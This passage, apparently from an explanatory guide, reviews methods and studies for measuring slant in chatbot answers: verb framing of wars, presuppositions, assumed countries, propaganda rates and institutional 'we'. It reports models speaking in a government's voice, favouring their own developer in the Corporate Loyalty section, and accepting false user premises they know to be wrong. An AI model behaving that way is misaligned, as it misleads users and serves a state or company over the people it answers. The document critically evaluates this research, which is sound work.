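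The main limitation for studying default perspective is that each summary gets only a yes or a no, so the framing rate, like OpenAI's bias score, does not show which side a text favours. An evaluator would need the other two levels of coding to find that out.

Comparing each summary with its source article avoids the need for a human summary. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) did this and found that most of the models it tested changed the framing in 14.5% to 16% of cases, and one small model in 34.5%. But it classified framing only as positive, neutral or negative, which is closer to tone than to Entman's definition. A summary that shifted the blame from the police to the protesters but stayed equally negative would not count as a change in framing.

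### Scoring power and agency

*Framing War Across Languages* (Xia and Gomez-Zara, 2026) offers a better way to measure how a text treats two opposing sides. It analysed 16,058 Wikipedia articles in 20 languages about battles in 158 wars since 1900. Wikipedia's editors wrote these articles, so the results are not direct evidence about language models, but the method would work on a chatbot's answers.

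They translated the articles into English and used software to break sentences into a subject, a verb and an object. A dictionary of more than 1,700 verbs then gave the subject and the object scores of +1, 0 or −1 for power (who controls the situation), agency (who acts with purpose) and sentiment. "Defeated", for instance, implies that its subject has power, whereas "survived" suggests vulnerability. The researchers matched each person, place or army to a country, and calculated the gap between the two sides in every article:

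gap = average score of the article's own side − average score of its enemy

In a Japanese article about a battle between Japan and Russia, Japan is the "own side". Calculating the gap within a single battle matters because it compares two sides of the same event.

Russian, Hebrew and Japanese articles gave their own side more power and agency than the enemy, and English articles gave their own side more agency. Arabic, Ukrainian and Vietnamese articles gave the enemy more of both. Battle outcomes are a simpler explanation for this than national pride in one group and a sense of victimhood in the other. The more battles a language's home countries had won, the larger its average power gap (correlation 0.95). Winners capture cities and losers retreat from them, so accurate articles would also produce much of this pattern.

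Xia and Gomez-Zara therefore estimated how the languages differed after accounting for whether the home side won, lost or drew, and for editing patterns such as how many people had worked on an article. The power gap was still 0.34 points larger in Japanese articles than in English ones, and 0.26 points smaller in Arabic ones. These remaining differences are better evidence of framing. They are not conclusive, because a narrow victory and a rout both count as a win.

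The dictionary also makes mistakes that a human coder would not. In Arabic, Ukrainian and Vietnamese articles, "condemn" was common in sentences where the dictionary scored the home side as stronger. In one, Sudan's foreign ministry condemns an Ethiopian military flight through Sudanese airspace, but a government that can only protest afterwards isn't obviously the more powerful party.

Articles in languages whose speakers had no part in a war were much alike, with similarity scores of 0.7 to 0.9, so they could serve as a reference for a chatbot's account of the same battle. An evaluator could ask a model about the battle in each side's language and in several outsiders' languages, calculate the gap for each answer, and see whether it moves towards the side whose language the user writes in.

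### Russia's verbs and Ukraine's

In *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026) applied a simpler kind of verb count to text that models wrote about the ongoing war in Ukraine. They had four models forecast prices on 111 prediction markets, where people bet on future events related to the war. They then analysed 444 reasoning traces (the text a model writes while working towards an answer), one for each model and market.

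Russia was the grammatical subject 60% to 66% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers also searched for verbs within 80 characters of each country's name and for sentences about one side's hypothetical success or failure.

| Wording | Russia | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| "capture" | 143 | 16 |
| "advance into" | 77 | 0 |
| "seize" | 14 | 1 |
| "hold" | 2 | 3 |
| "If [this side] succeeds" | 60 | 0 |
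| "If [this side] fails" | 2 | 5 |

Khandoga and colleagues conclude that models trained on English text habitually describe the war from the attacker's side, and they use the word counts to illustrate this. Their main finding is that English news made the models overestimate Russian gains.

Much of the pattern would appear in a fair account too. Russia invaded Ukraine, and its forces were on the offensive for most of 2025, when most of these markets were open, so an accurate text would not show the two armies advancing into each other's territory equally often. Of the 111 markets, 65 were about territory, typically whether Russia would take a certain town by a certain date. A model can hardly discuss that question without putting "Russia" near "capture". A search for words that appear near each other may even count "Russia is unlikely to capture the town", unless the researchers removed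 such cases when they checked the matches by hand.

The news articles could be another source of the framing. In all 444 traces, the models had also received English news, a war map and traders' comments. If an article described Russian troops advancing into a town, a model may have repeated that description. This would still affect users of a chatbot that searches the web, but it would reflect the sources rather than the model's own default.

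The 77-to-0 count is therefore weak evidence of framing. Other rows are harder to explain by events. Only three of the 65 territorial markets ended in a "yes", so in most cases the town did not change hands by the deadline. Yet "hold" appeared near Ukraine three times. The models also wrote 60 times about what would happen if Russia succeeded and twice about what would happen if it failed, although the questions left both outcomes open. More than half of those 60 came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose training data extended past the outcomes.

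The forecast results are inconclusive. When English news moved a forecast towards a Russian capture, the move was wrong 64% to 72% of the time. Khandoga and colleagues compare this with the 50% expected from guessing, but when nearly every market ends in "no", most prices must eventually fall, so even random upward moves would usually be wrong. An army can also gain ground every week and still not reach the town by the deadline.

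Some checks would need only small changes to the study. The researchers also ran the models without news, so counting the same verbs in those traces would show how much of the pattern came from the articles. They tried inverted questions, asking whether Russia would fail to capture a place, but Russia is still the subject of those questions. They could ask about nearly the same outcome with Ukraine as the subject: "Will Ukraine still hold the town on June 1?"

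A record of events would provide a baseline for the verb counts. "Capture" appeared about nine times as often near Russia as near Ukraine (143 times versus 16). If Russia had taken eight places for every one that Ukraine took, events would explain almost all of the difference, but if the true ratio were two to one, the ratio in the text would be more than four times too high.

The most direct control is to change the names and keep the events the same. An evaluator would list troop movements without loaded verbs, then ask a model to describe three versions of the list, each with different names.

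| Version | If the verbs follow events | If the verbs follow the names |
|---|---|---|
| Real names | Russia gets most of the offensive verbs | Russia gets most of the offensive verbs |
| Names swapped | Ukraine gets them | Russia still gets a large share |
| Invented names | The attacker gets them | The attacker gets fewer than Russia did |

The version with real names can't distinguish the explanations, and it is the only one that the 444 traces contain.

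Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, tested seven open-weight models with a similar design. They wrote 61 scenarios in which one country violates international law against another, then swapped the attacker and the target and kept every other detail the same. Some pairs of countries were in conflict or political tension, such as Russia and Ukraine. Others, included for comparison, were on good terms, such as France and Germany, or were fictional. A judge model rated how differently each model treated the two versions on five measures, each scored from 0 to 3.

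All seven models were less consistent about countries in conflict or tension than about the comparison pairs. In six of them, the inconsistency increased most in framing, meaning how loaded or neutral the language was. Differences in framing rose by an average of 0.31 points, and differences in how responsibility was assigned rose by 0.25. Differences in the depth of the arguments were larger than either, but they were almost as large when the researchers only reworded the opening sentence of a prompt. Without that comparison, ordinary variation between answers would have looked like political bias. Any bias the judge had about the countries seems to have mattered little, since hiding their names hardly changed its scores.

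Swapping names can make a scenario seem implausible. Qwen3.5-122B rejected the premise for only one of the two countries in 22% of the pairs in conflict or tension. A model that rejects a story in which Ukraine invades Russia may be responding to the facts of the war rather than favouring a side. Invented names avoid this problem but remove the associations that the evaluator wants to study.

A model's account of the war in Ukraine can also be checked against real events. In September 2022, Ukrainian forces advanced rapidly through the Kharkiv region while Russian forces retreated. If a model's verbs reflect events, its account of that month should often describe Ukraine as advancing. It may also describe Ukraine as "liberating" towns that Russia had "captured". A verb count would include this as a difference in framing, but the towns were Ukrainian before the invasion, so a coder would have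 to decide how much of the difference is slant and how much is accurate description.

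## Finding what an answer takes for granted

"Ukraine liberated the town" and its denial, "Ukraine did not liberate the town," both take for granted that an occupying force held the town. That assumption was correct in the Kharkiv region in 2022, but the two sides may disagree about what other answers take for granted.

### The presupposition test

Linguists call a word or construction that creates a presupposition a trigger. These are some common ones, with invented examples about the wolf hunt.

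| Trigger | Example | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Factive verb ("know", "realise", "regret") | "Voters realise that the hunt is cruel." | The hunt is cruel |
| Definite description or possessive | "the region's wolf problem" | The region has a wolf problem |
| Change-of-state verb ("stop", "start", "continue") | "The ministry should stop ignoring farmers." | The ministry has been ignoring farmers |
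| "Again" or "still" | "Wolves are a danger again." | Wolves were a danger before |
| Time clause ("after", "when") | "Losses rose after the ministry abandoned the farmers." | The ministry abandoned the farmers |

A trigger only shows the evaluator where to look for an assumption. The evaluator then negates the sentence or turns it into a question and checks whether the assumption survives, as it did with the minister's failed plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists adding "if" or "maybe" as tests. For example, "Maybe it's the knave that stole the tarts" leaves open whether the knave did it but still implies that somebody stole the tarts.

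Suppose a chatbot writes: "A hunt would bring the region's wolf problem under control again."

| Version | Is there a wolf problem? | Would a hunt control it? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes |
| "A hunt would not bring the region's wolf problem under control again." | Yes | No |
| "Would a hunt bring the region's wolf problem under control again?" | Yes | Left open |
| "Maybe a hunt would bring the region's wolf problem under control again." | Yes | Left open |

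The evaluator then writes each surviving assumption as a separate sentence. Here they are "The region has a wolf problem" and, because of "again", "The region once had its wolf problem under control." Finally, the evaluator checks whether anyone in the dispute denies either assumption. The hunt's opponents deny the first, so the chatbot's sentence reflects the hunters' view on that point.

Most presuppositions are harmless. "The region's government" presupposes that the region has a government, which nobody disputes. Evaluators should therefore use each side's own statements to list the contested claims before reading any answers. They can then count how many times per 1,000 words each side's claims appear as presuppositions.

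The test has exceptions. A speaker can reject a presupposition, as in "The hunt didn't solve the wolf problem, because there never was one", so the coder should negate the sentence without adding an explanation. Verbs such as "say" and "believe" can also limit an assumption to the person quoted. "Farmers believe that their wolf problem is getting worse" doesn't commit the chatbot to the view that there is a problem. But attribution removes the slant only when it is accurate, and the attribution in the earlier wolf answer that scored 3 was not.

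### Presuppositions in political speeches

*ChatGPT for President! Presupposed content in politicians versus GPT-generated texts* (Garassino, Brocca and Masia, 2025) compares eight speeches by four French and Italian politicians with eight imitations that ChatGPT-4 wrote in February 2024. The researchers counted only presuppositions they judged potentially manipulative, meaning that the content was questionable or possibly false. For example, Giorgia Meloni's promise to smash "the Euromonster" takes for granted that the European Union is a monster.

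ChatGPT's texts contained more of these presuppositions per 1,000 words than the politicians' speeches did. The politicians relied more on definite descriptions, often to attack someone, as in Elly Schlein's "your inhuman decree". ChatGPT more often used verbs such as "build", "defend" and "reinforce" to state a position. Six such verbs appeared 17 times in its imitations of Schlein and twice in her own speeches, even though the imitations were about a third shorter. For Emmanuel Macron, the counts were closer, at 13 and 10.

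Some of these verbs are doubtful triggers. "We must build a fairer Europe" suggests that Europe isn't fair enough yet. But "We are not defending our borders" doesn't clearly imply that anyone threatens them, so "defend" passes the negation test less convincingly than "stop". Including such verbs may have raised ChatGPT's count.

The two coders agreed closely on which trigger each presupposition used (0.82 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect). They didn't measure how closely they agreed on which presuppositions to include, and they settled their differences by discussion. A coder's own politics could matter most when choosing what to include, because someone who regards the European Union as a monster would see nothing questionable in Meloni's phrase.

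Garassino and colleagues told ChatGPT which politician to imitate and supplied the opening lines of a real speech, so their results don't show its default perspective. An evaluator could use the same method to code a model's answers to neutral questions about immigration or the European Union, where any contested presuppositions would come from the model rather than the prompt.

### Introduced by the model or accepted from the user

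Only assumptions that the model introduces itself are direct evidence of a default. If a user asks how the region should deal with its wolf problem and the model lists several options, the model has accepted the user's assumption that the wolves are a problem. This may just be another form of the mirroring that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues measured. If the user asks only whether the region should allow a hunt, and the answer refers to "the wolf problem", the model has introduced the assumption.

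*LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025) tested whether models accept false presuppositions about German politics. Its 1,104 questions placed a party's leader at a rival party's conference. One asked whether the audience had failed to applaud after a Social Democrat's speech to the Christian Democrats. The right response was to say that no such speech took place.

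*Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) used false claims about what parties stand for. It took 38 policy statements from the Wahl-O-Mat, an official German tool that compares voters' opinions with the parties' own answers. One loaded question was whether voters had discovered that the Christian Democrats wanted to replace the euro with a German currency, a change the party opposes.

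Both studies tested the same three models. Annotators labelled each answer as accepting the false presupposition, rejecting it or being too imprecise to tell.

| Model | Conference visits: accepted | Conference visits: rejected | Party positions: accepted | Party positions: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 84% | 41% | 38% |
| Llama 3 8B | 50% | 16% | 31% | 21% |
| Mistral 7B | 92% | 2% | 64% | 10% |

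GPT-4o probably did much better on the conference questions because the events were unlikely. Sieker and colleagues deliberately made the claims blatantly false, and some questions described politicians singing karaoke or performing magic at the rival conference. GPT-4o accepted 2% of these odder events, compared with 18% of ordinary ones such as speeches. However, a false claim about a party's policy can sound normal.

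A model may also accept a false claim because it lacks the relevant knowledge. To check this, Lachenmaier and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly whether each party held each position, in both a positive and a negative form, three times each. It answered 76.5% of these questions correctly. Even when it got all six direct answers right, it rejected the false presupposition in all three attempts at a loaded question only 53% of the time. GPT-4o therefore often failed to correct the user despite having the relevant knowledge.

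The three models are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. But pairing direct questions with loaded ones is still useful, because it distinguishes a model that doesn't know a fact from one that knows it but fails to correct the user.

A model can reveal its default point of view by accepting some groups' assumptions more readily than others'. GPT-4o rejected false claims about the far-right AfD more readily than claims about other parties, even when its direct answers suggested weak knowledge. The researchers don't settle whether this reflects a bias against the AfD or a general habit of challenging controversial claims, though it could be either. The conference results are even harder to interpret because a Social Democrat is more likely than an AfD politician to address the Left party.

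A fairer test would use equally plausible assumptions from both sides. Suppose a model accepts "the wolf problem" in 80 of 100 questions from hunters, but "the needless killing of wolves" in only 40 of 100 questions from opponents of hunting. A test with only neutral questions would miss this difference if the model used neither phrase in its answers.

### The country an answer assumes

An assumed country is easier to identify than a contested political claim. If a user asks when to file a tax return and the model replies "You must file by April 15", the reply takes American rules for granted. "You don't have to file by April 15" would do the same. No single word triggers the assumption, so this is a presupposition in a looser sense, but coders can usually recognise the country from a date, law or agency.

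Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, counted these assumptions in answers to 60 underspecified prompts. The prompts were short phrases about public rules and services, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms" and "Unemployment insurance and its coverage". Wang and Suresh removed the names of countries, laws and agencies, and a bilingual researcher wrote matching English and Chinese versions.

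Four American models (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three Chinese ones (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B) answered the prompts. Each did so with no added system prompt, with an instruction to be helpful and concise, and with an instruction to "give only one answer". One answer per combination gave 60 × 7 × 2 × 3 = 2,520 answers.

A bilingual annotator read all of them, without knowing which model had written which, and gave each one a label.

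| Label | When it applies | An answer about income tax |
|---|---|---|
| US | Names the United States or relies on its institutions | Gives federal tax brackets and mentions the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) |
| China | Names China or relies on its institutions | Gives China's individual tax brackets |
| Other | Relies on one other country or region | Gives Britain's rates |
| Multiple | Names two or more countries and doesn't settle on one | Gives American and Chinese brackets |
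| Generic | Gives principles that fit no particular country | Says that most countries tax higher incomes at higher rates |
| None | Refuses or goes off topic | Declines to discuss tax |

The study's best-known figures come from the condition in which models had to give a single answer. In that condition, 74.5% of answers to English prompts assumed US rules, and 53.3% of answers to Chinese prompts assumed Chinese rules. The figures for the other two conditions come from combining the published results for the American and Chinese models.

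| System prompt | English prompts: US rules | Chinese prompts: China's rules |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 24% | 51% |
| Helpful and concise | 25% | 45% |
| Only one answer | 75% | 53% |

Without the instruction to give one answer, the Chinese default in Chinese is stronger than the American default in English, the opposite of what the 74.5% suggests. With no system prompt, about half of the Chinese answers assumed China, while 72% of the English answers compared several countries or stayed generic. Adding the instruction tripled the share of English answers that assumed the United States but hardly changed the share of Chinese answers that assumed China. The instruction is therefore a good way to test which country a model assumes when it has to pick one, but results obtained with it overstate how often an ordinary English-speaking user would get an answer that assumes the United States.

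The language pattern held in all seven models under all three conditions. Even the Chinese models assumed US rules in 81% of English answers when they had to give a single answer. Lim and Röttger found that a model's origin mattered more than language for bias on some political topics, but a model's choice of tax or labour rules seems to depend much more on the language of the question.

Wang and Suresh don't claim that language alone causes the difference. English training text may mention American institutions more often, and people who rate answers during later training may prefer American ones. Companies that provide models through an API may add hidden instructions about location. The study can't separate these explanations from one another or from the effects of translation.

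The Chinese wording and script may have suggested a country. The prompts used Simplified characters, and in Ko's test on Taiwan, changing only the script reversed an answer. One prompt also used the term for "administrative reconsideration", a procedure in mainland Chinese law. Repeating the test in Traditional characters, with terms used in Taiwan, would show how much of the 51% depends on such cues.

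The prompts are also unlike most real questions. A person who types "Minimum wage setting mechanisms" may want a general overview, so a generic answer is reasonable, whereas someone who asks "What's the minimum wage?" needs a figure. Wang and Suresh recommend that models ask users where they live, but they didn't give that response its own label, so their results don't show how often models asked.

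Wang and Suresh used a human annotator instead of a judge model because a judge may have the same default as the models it grades. A judge that treats the IRS as "the tax office" could label an American answer as generic. A human can make the same mistake, and this annotator could see which language each answer was in. But when an independent coder relabelled 150 answers, the two coders agreed on 83% (0.78 after correcting for chance). Wang and Suresh didn't test whether a judge model would have done worse, although their hand-coded answers are well suited to that test.

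### Scoring an American default

Other researchers have used judge models to look for American defaults. In *WILDSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) collected 3,077 real English questions, mostly on sensitive subjects such as health, money and law. Their judge model followed a rubric with three steps:

1. Check whether the question indicates a country, for example by mentioning Medicare or Britain's National Health Service.
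2. If it doesn't, look for American agencies, laws, licences or dollar amounts that the answer presents as standard.
3. Fail the answer if it contains any of these without clearly saying that they are American.

On average, about 9% of answers failed without web search and 13% with it. Search raised the failure rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from about 10% to 21% but lowered it for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from about 14% to 9%. The researchers tested only whether search reduced failures, so they don't report whether Claude's increase was statistically significant.

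These rates are lower than Wang and Suresh's partly because many real questions, such as which foods are high in protein, don't depend on any country's rules. Another reason is that American answers pass the rubric if they are labelled as American.

The rubric was difficult to apply consistently. Agreement between the two human annotators on this criterion was only 0.28, and it rose to 0.40 after they discussed their differences, still the lowest of all the criteria reported. One answer given as an example of US bias suggested ways to make money, including eBay, Uber and DoorDash. eBay and Uber operate in many countries, so it isn't obvious that this answer assumes an American reader. In a check of 31 answers, the judge model was wrong about 17%. That error rate is higher than most of the failure rates it was measuring, so small differences between models mean little.

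In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) gave the judge an easier task. They wrote 44 questions whose answers vary by country, such as "What is the national emergency phone number?", and translated them into 12 languages. Annotators supplied the correct answers for 49 combinations of language and country, so the judge only had to compare a model's answer with this list. It agreed with human checkers 92% of the time in a sample of 80. Replacing it with a judge from another company produced almost identical US-bias scores.

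An American answer may also be correct elsewhere. According to the researchers' data, the legal drinking age is 21 in both Indonesia and the United States, so "21" in reply to an Indonesian question proves nothing. They therefore subtract the overlap that they would expect:

US bias = share of answers that include the US answer − share of local answers that match the US answer

Across 32 models and the 11 languages other than English, the average was 0.50 − 0.26 = 0.24.

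The three methods can disagree about the same answer. Suppose a user who hasn't named a country asks when income tax returns are due. The last column is for a question asked in a language other than English.

| Answer | Wang and Suresh | Ceron and colleagues | Mor-Lan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "April 15." | US | Fail | US answer |
| "In the United States, April 15." | US | Pass | US answer |
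| "April 15 in the United States and January 31 in Britain." | Multiple | Pass | US answer |
| "Which country do you live in?" | Probably Generic | Pass | No US answer |

The third answer shows why 0.24 is not a pure measure of an American default. A model that listed every country's answer to every question would always include the American one, so it would score 1 − 0.26 = 0.74 even though it treated all countries alike. Models trained to follow instructions had a higher US bias than their earlier versions, but they also gave more answers per question, and the two increases were closely correlated (0.95). Mor-Lan and colleagues interpret this as a habit of using the United States as the standard comparison. That may be right, but to confirm it they would need to compare how often models add the United States with how often they add other foreign countries.

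The breakdown of the American answers is more informative than the total. In 17.5% of all responses, the model gave the correct local answer and added the American one. The American answer replaced the local one in only 6.5%. For example, one model answered a French question about when "the constitution" was signed with the date of the US Constitution. These replacements are the clearest evidence of a default, and they would mislead a user far more than an unnecessary extra example.

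In another 8.7%, the model chose an answer correct in the United States and in some countries where the language is spoken, but not in others. For example, one model answered a Spanish question about the emergency number with "911", which is correct in the United States and Mexico but not in Spain, where the number is 112. This answer may reflect a Mexican default rather than an American one, since models generally favoured countries with more speakers of the language. Among Spanish-speaking countries, answers for Mexico, Spain and Argentina appeared more often than expected, and those for Honduras and Bolivia less often.

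Naming the country in the prompt helps distinguish a default from missing knowledge. The researchers repeated the test with prompts such as "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" If a model answers correctly when the prompt names Mexico but gives the American answer when it doesn't, it has the fact but defaults to the wrong country. If it still answers "the US dollar" when the prompt names Mexico, the error is factual.

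## Testing whether a model speaks for a government or its developer

A model that answers "April 15" when asked when tax returns are due assumes an American reader, but it doesn't present itself as American. The DeepSeek answer about Taiwan went further by using "we", which presented the chatbot as a member of one side. An institutional voice like this is easy to notice, but a model can favour a government or its developer without writing "we". Evaluators therefore need to code the pronouns and compare how a model treats different institutions.

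### Coding "we"

The English "we" can include the person addressed ("Shall we eat?") or exclude them ("We're eating at six. What about you?"). Linguists call these uses inclusive and exclusive. Vietnamese uses *chúng ta* for the inclusive "we" and *chúng tôi* for the exclusive. Most Mandarin speakers use *wǒmen* for both, so someone coding Chinese answers has to rely on context, as in English.

*Who is we?* (Rehbein, Ruppenhofer and Bernauer, 2022) sorts 1,163 uses of "we", "us" and "our" from 36 speeches in the German parliament into nine classes, including the country, the government, the parliament and one party. Its guidelines rely on substitution tests, under which a pronoun refers to the country if "we Germans" can replace it and is generic if "one" can. The codes below apply the same method to chatbots, with invented examples.

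| Code | Replacement that keeps the meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity | "people" | "We still don't know how life began." |
| Speaker and reader | "you and I" | "Let's fix the first formula, and then we can check the totals." |
| Authorial | "I" | "As we saw above, the treaty has two parts." |
| Developer | the company's name | "We trained this model to protect your privacy." |
| Nation or government | "our country" or "the government" | "We will never accept foreign interference in our elections." |
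| Quoted speech | the name of the person quoted | The minister said, "We will not negotiate." |

Only the developer and nation codes are evidence of an institutional voice. The humanity code instead implies that the model is a person. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of undesirable behaviour in AI assistants, has a judge prompt for that problem, which counts "we humans" and "our emotions" but not "let's figure this out" or "as we discussed". It also excludes conversations in which the user asked the model to play a person. Evaluators testing for an institutional voice need a similar exclusion. If a user asks for a minister's speech, the "we" in it refers to the minister's side, so it counts as quoted speech. A shop's customer-service bot that writes "We'll refund you" isn't showing a default either, because the operator has told it to speak for the shop.

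Recording whether "we" includes the reader also helps with the nation code. "Our economy is slowing", written to an anonymous user, assumes that the user is a compatriot, much as an unexplained "April 15" does. In DeepSeek's "We resolutely oppose", "we" means the state, and the reader could be anyone, including a foreigner. According to The Diplomat, the DeepSeek answer also predicted that reunification would come "through our joint efforts", where "our" could include a Chinese reader but not a British one.

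The two people who coded the German speeches agreed well overall (0.82, where 1 is perfect). They agreed best on uses of "we" that referred to the country (0.92 on a measure calculated separately for each class) and less on generic uses (0.65), and they confused the country with the government only 11 times. The codes that matter most for allegiance are therefore among the easier ones to apply. Agreement on chatbot answers might be lower, though, because a politician's "we" usually refers to a group the politician belongs to, which helps the coder identify it. Of the 167 uses that referred to the government, 166 came from members of the governing parties. A chatbot belongs to no parliament or party, so the coder doesn't have that clue.

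Rehbein and colleagues also trained software to do the coding. The best version was right 52% of the time, compared with 37% for always guessing the most common class for each form of the pronoun. Current judge models would probably do much better than this 2022 system.

The final score should be the share of answers that use "we" at least once to mean a nation or developer. Counting pronouns instead would let one answer with 12 of them outweigh 11 answers with one each.

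### Examples and rates for DeepSeek

Most of the published evidence about DeepSeek's "we" consists of examples, including the Taiwan answers, which one person collected on one day. Examples show that a model can speak for an institution, but measuring how often it does so requires a rate over a defined set of prompts.

For *Controlling information in the age of AI*, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders put more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics to the Chinese chatbots DeepSeek, Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen. DeepSeek's replies about a lead-poisoning scandal involving hundreds of children were vague, and one sentence, beginning "We firmly believe", expressed confidence that such problems could be solved with the Party and the government in charge. But the group doesn't report how many answers used "we" or repeated the official line, so readers can't calculate how often either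 happened.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, when asked in Chinese about the challenges of regulating the internet, wrote "We always abide by laws and regulations". In *Is DeepSeek a New Voice Among LLMs in Public Opinion Simulation?* (2025), Qi, Huang and colleagues asked the same model to play survey respondents, and at least once it answered as "we" in the voice of the Chinese party and government. An answer given in a requested role normally doesn't show a model's default point of view, but the requested role here was an ordinary citizen, so the government's voice was the model's own addition.

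Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) do give rates in *Analysis of LLM Bias*, but for propaganda in general. They took 1,200 news stories from a Taiwanese platform that tracks online trolls and turned each into a general question without names, places or dates. For example, a story about layoffs at one factory would become a question about the social effects of corporate downsizing. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high answered every question in Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese and English, giving 7,200 answers.

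GPT-4o then scored each answer from 0 to 3 on five features of Chinese state propaganda:

- agreement with official ideology and narratives
- selection of information and sources
- emotional appeals and symbols
- treatment of dissent
- slogans and formulaic language

A score of 1 on any feature was enough for the label "propaganda".

| Language of the question | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini-high |
|---|---|---|
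| Simplified Chinese | 6.83% | 4.83% |
| Traditional Chinese | 2.42% | 1.58% |
| English | 0.08% | 0.17% |

The language made more difference than the model. Answers from OpenAI's o3-mini-high in Simplified Chinese were labeled propaganda twice as often as DeepSeek's in Traditional Chinese. OpenAI probably didn't train o3-mini-high to speak for Beijing. A better explanation is that both models learned phrases from mainland Chinese text, and that the threshold for the label is low enough for some of those phrases to meet it.

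The gap between the models in Simplified Chinese is also small, at 82 answers against 58. One person checked a sample of GPT-4o's labels. The paper describes sampling 30 answers labelled as propaganda and 30 unlabelled answers for each model, but its accuracy figures are only consistent with 15 labelled and 45 unlabelled. If so, the annotator confirmed 12 of DeepSeek's 15 propaganda labels and found one missed case among the other 45 answers. That is about 2%, as large as the gap between the models, but a single miss is too few to estimate an error rate.

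A second score separates the models more clearly. GPT-4o found anti-American sentiment in 60 of DeepSeek's 1,200 answers in Simplified Chinese and in none of o3-mini-high's. The human check supports this label better, with 27 of 30 confirmed. But a text can criticize the United States without speaking for China, and a European newspaper could easily receive the same label.

Reporters Without Borders found almost identical answers in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese, whereas Huang and colleagues found almost no propaganda in English. The choice of questions probably explains most of the difference. Reporters Without Borders asked about subjects such as Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner who died in Chinese detention, while an English question about corporate downsizing is unlikely to prompt any mention of China. The 6.83% rate therefore applies to general questions and would seriously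 underestimate the rate for questions about Chinese politics. Even in Huang and colleagues' study, DeepSeek's rate on international relations was 23% in Simplified Chinese.

None of these studies measures how often a model uses "we" to mean a state. CAISI's narrative scores count talking points, so they don't measure it either. Measuring that rate would require applying the codes to a full set of answers, including refusals.

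### Allegiance without "we"

A low rate would still be weak evidence that a model has no allegiance, because models tend to write impersonally. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three models revise 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and revised by hand. The models cut the number of pronouns by 40% to 60% when asked for a general revision, and by 31% to 56% when asked for minimal edits. The students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of any type of word by less than 5%.

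One student had written that "we are always looking for the 'next thing'" in technology. A model replaced this with a sentence about "the relentless pursuit of technological advancement". The counts cover all pronouns, so they don't show how many uses of "we" disappeared, but Abdulhai and colleagues describe the change as a move from first-person writing towards impersonal, academic prose. In a separate experiment, essays that people wrote mainly with a model's help had about half as many pronouns as essays people wrote alone.

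The same kind of edit can hide an institutional voice without changing the position. "We resolutely oppose any form of Taiwan independence" could become "Taiwan independence in any form is unacceptable." Both versions are equally close to Beijing's position, but a reader may find the second harder to recognise as one party's view because it has no "we".

Real answers also express partisan views in phrases with no first-person pronoun. Qwen called reports of concentration camps for Uyghurs "baseless speculation", and Ernie attributed such reports to "forces hostile against China". A developer could also remove every "we" from its model's answers with one line in the system prompt, and the model would then pass a pronoun test while remaining just as partisan.

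### Comparing a model with its rivals

Comparing systems' answers can reveal allegiance that doesn't show in their pronouns. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) asked eight chatbots and models 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China. They included DeepSeek-R1 twice, once through DeepSeek's own service and once through a copy hosted on Amazon's cloud.

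Their first method uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each question, they measured the distance between one model's answer and each of the others', averaged the distances, and tested whether the model stood out. In the second method, a judge model scored each answer for evasiveness, refusal and framing, and they compared the model's scores with the median of the other models' scores. DeepSeek-R1 stood out on DeepSeek's own service but not on Amazon's.

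This suggests that much of the difference came from something DeepSeek added around the model. Reporters Without Borders may have encountered such a layer when it asked DeepSeek to list China's Nobel laureates. Several names appeared, but the whole answer vanished as soon as the chatbot began to write "Liu", probably because a separate filter removed it.

However, a distance doesn't show which side an answer favours, and it can't reveal an allegiance that all the models share. If seven American models described an event in the US government's terms and one Chinese model didn't, the Chinese model would stand out even if its account were the fairest. Arbabi and Kerschbaum acknowledge that the other models are a reference and may be biased.

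In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models discuss bad news about their own developer more favourably than bad news about other companies. The study covers 21 models, three from each of seven companies, and 206 negative stories about those companies. Most of the stories came from the New York Times and from links on Hacker News, a technology forum, between April 2024 and April 2026. Finke and Casper registered their hypotheses and methods before running the experiment.

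The researchers put the stories into 25 prompt templates. Some asked for a summary or asked whether the story was accurate. Others asked whether the user should cancel a subscription, whether an employee should leave the company or whether the company should replace its leaders. Judge models scored the language, content and completeness of each answer from 1 to 5, without being told which model had written it. The average score measures how favourable the answer was to the company in the story.

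### Calculating partiality

The raw scores can't settle the question, because some companies have worse scandals than others. Suppose that judges rate answers from 0 (entirely unfavourable) to 1 (entirely favourable) and that an invented company, Acme, gets these results:

| Who answers | Stories about Acme | Stories about other companies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acme's model | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
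| Rival models | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.04 |

Acme's model is 0.12 more favourable to Acme than to other companies. But rival models are also kinder to Acme, by 0.04, presumably because its scandals are milder. Subtracting the second difference from the first leaves only the extra favour that Acme's own model shows:

partiality = (0.62 − 0.50) − (0.55 − 0.51) = 0.12 − 0.04 = 0.08

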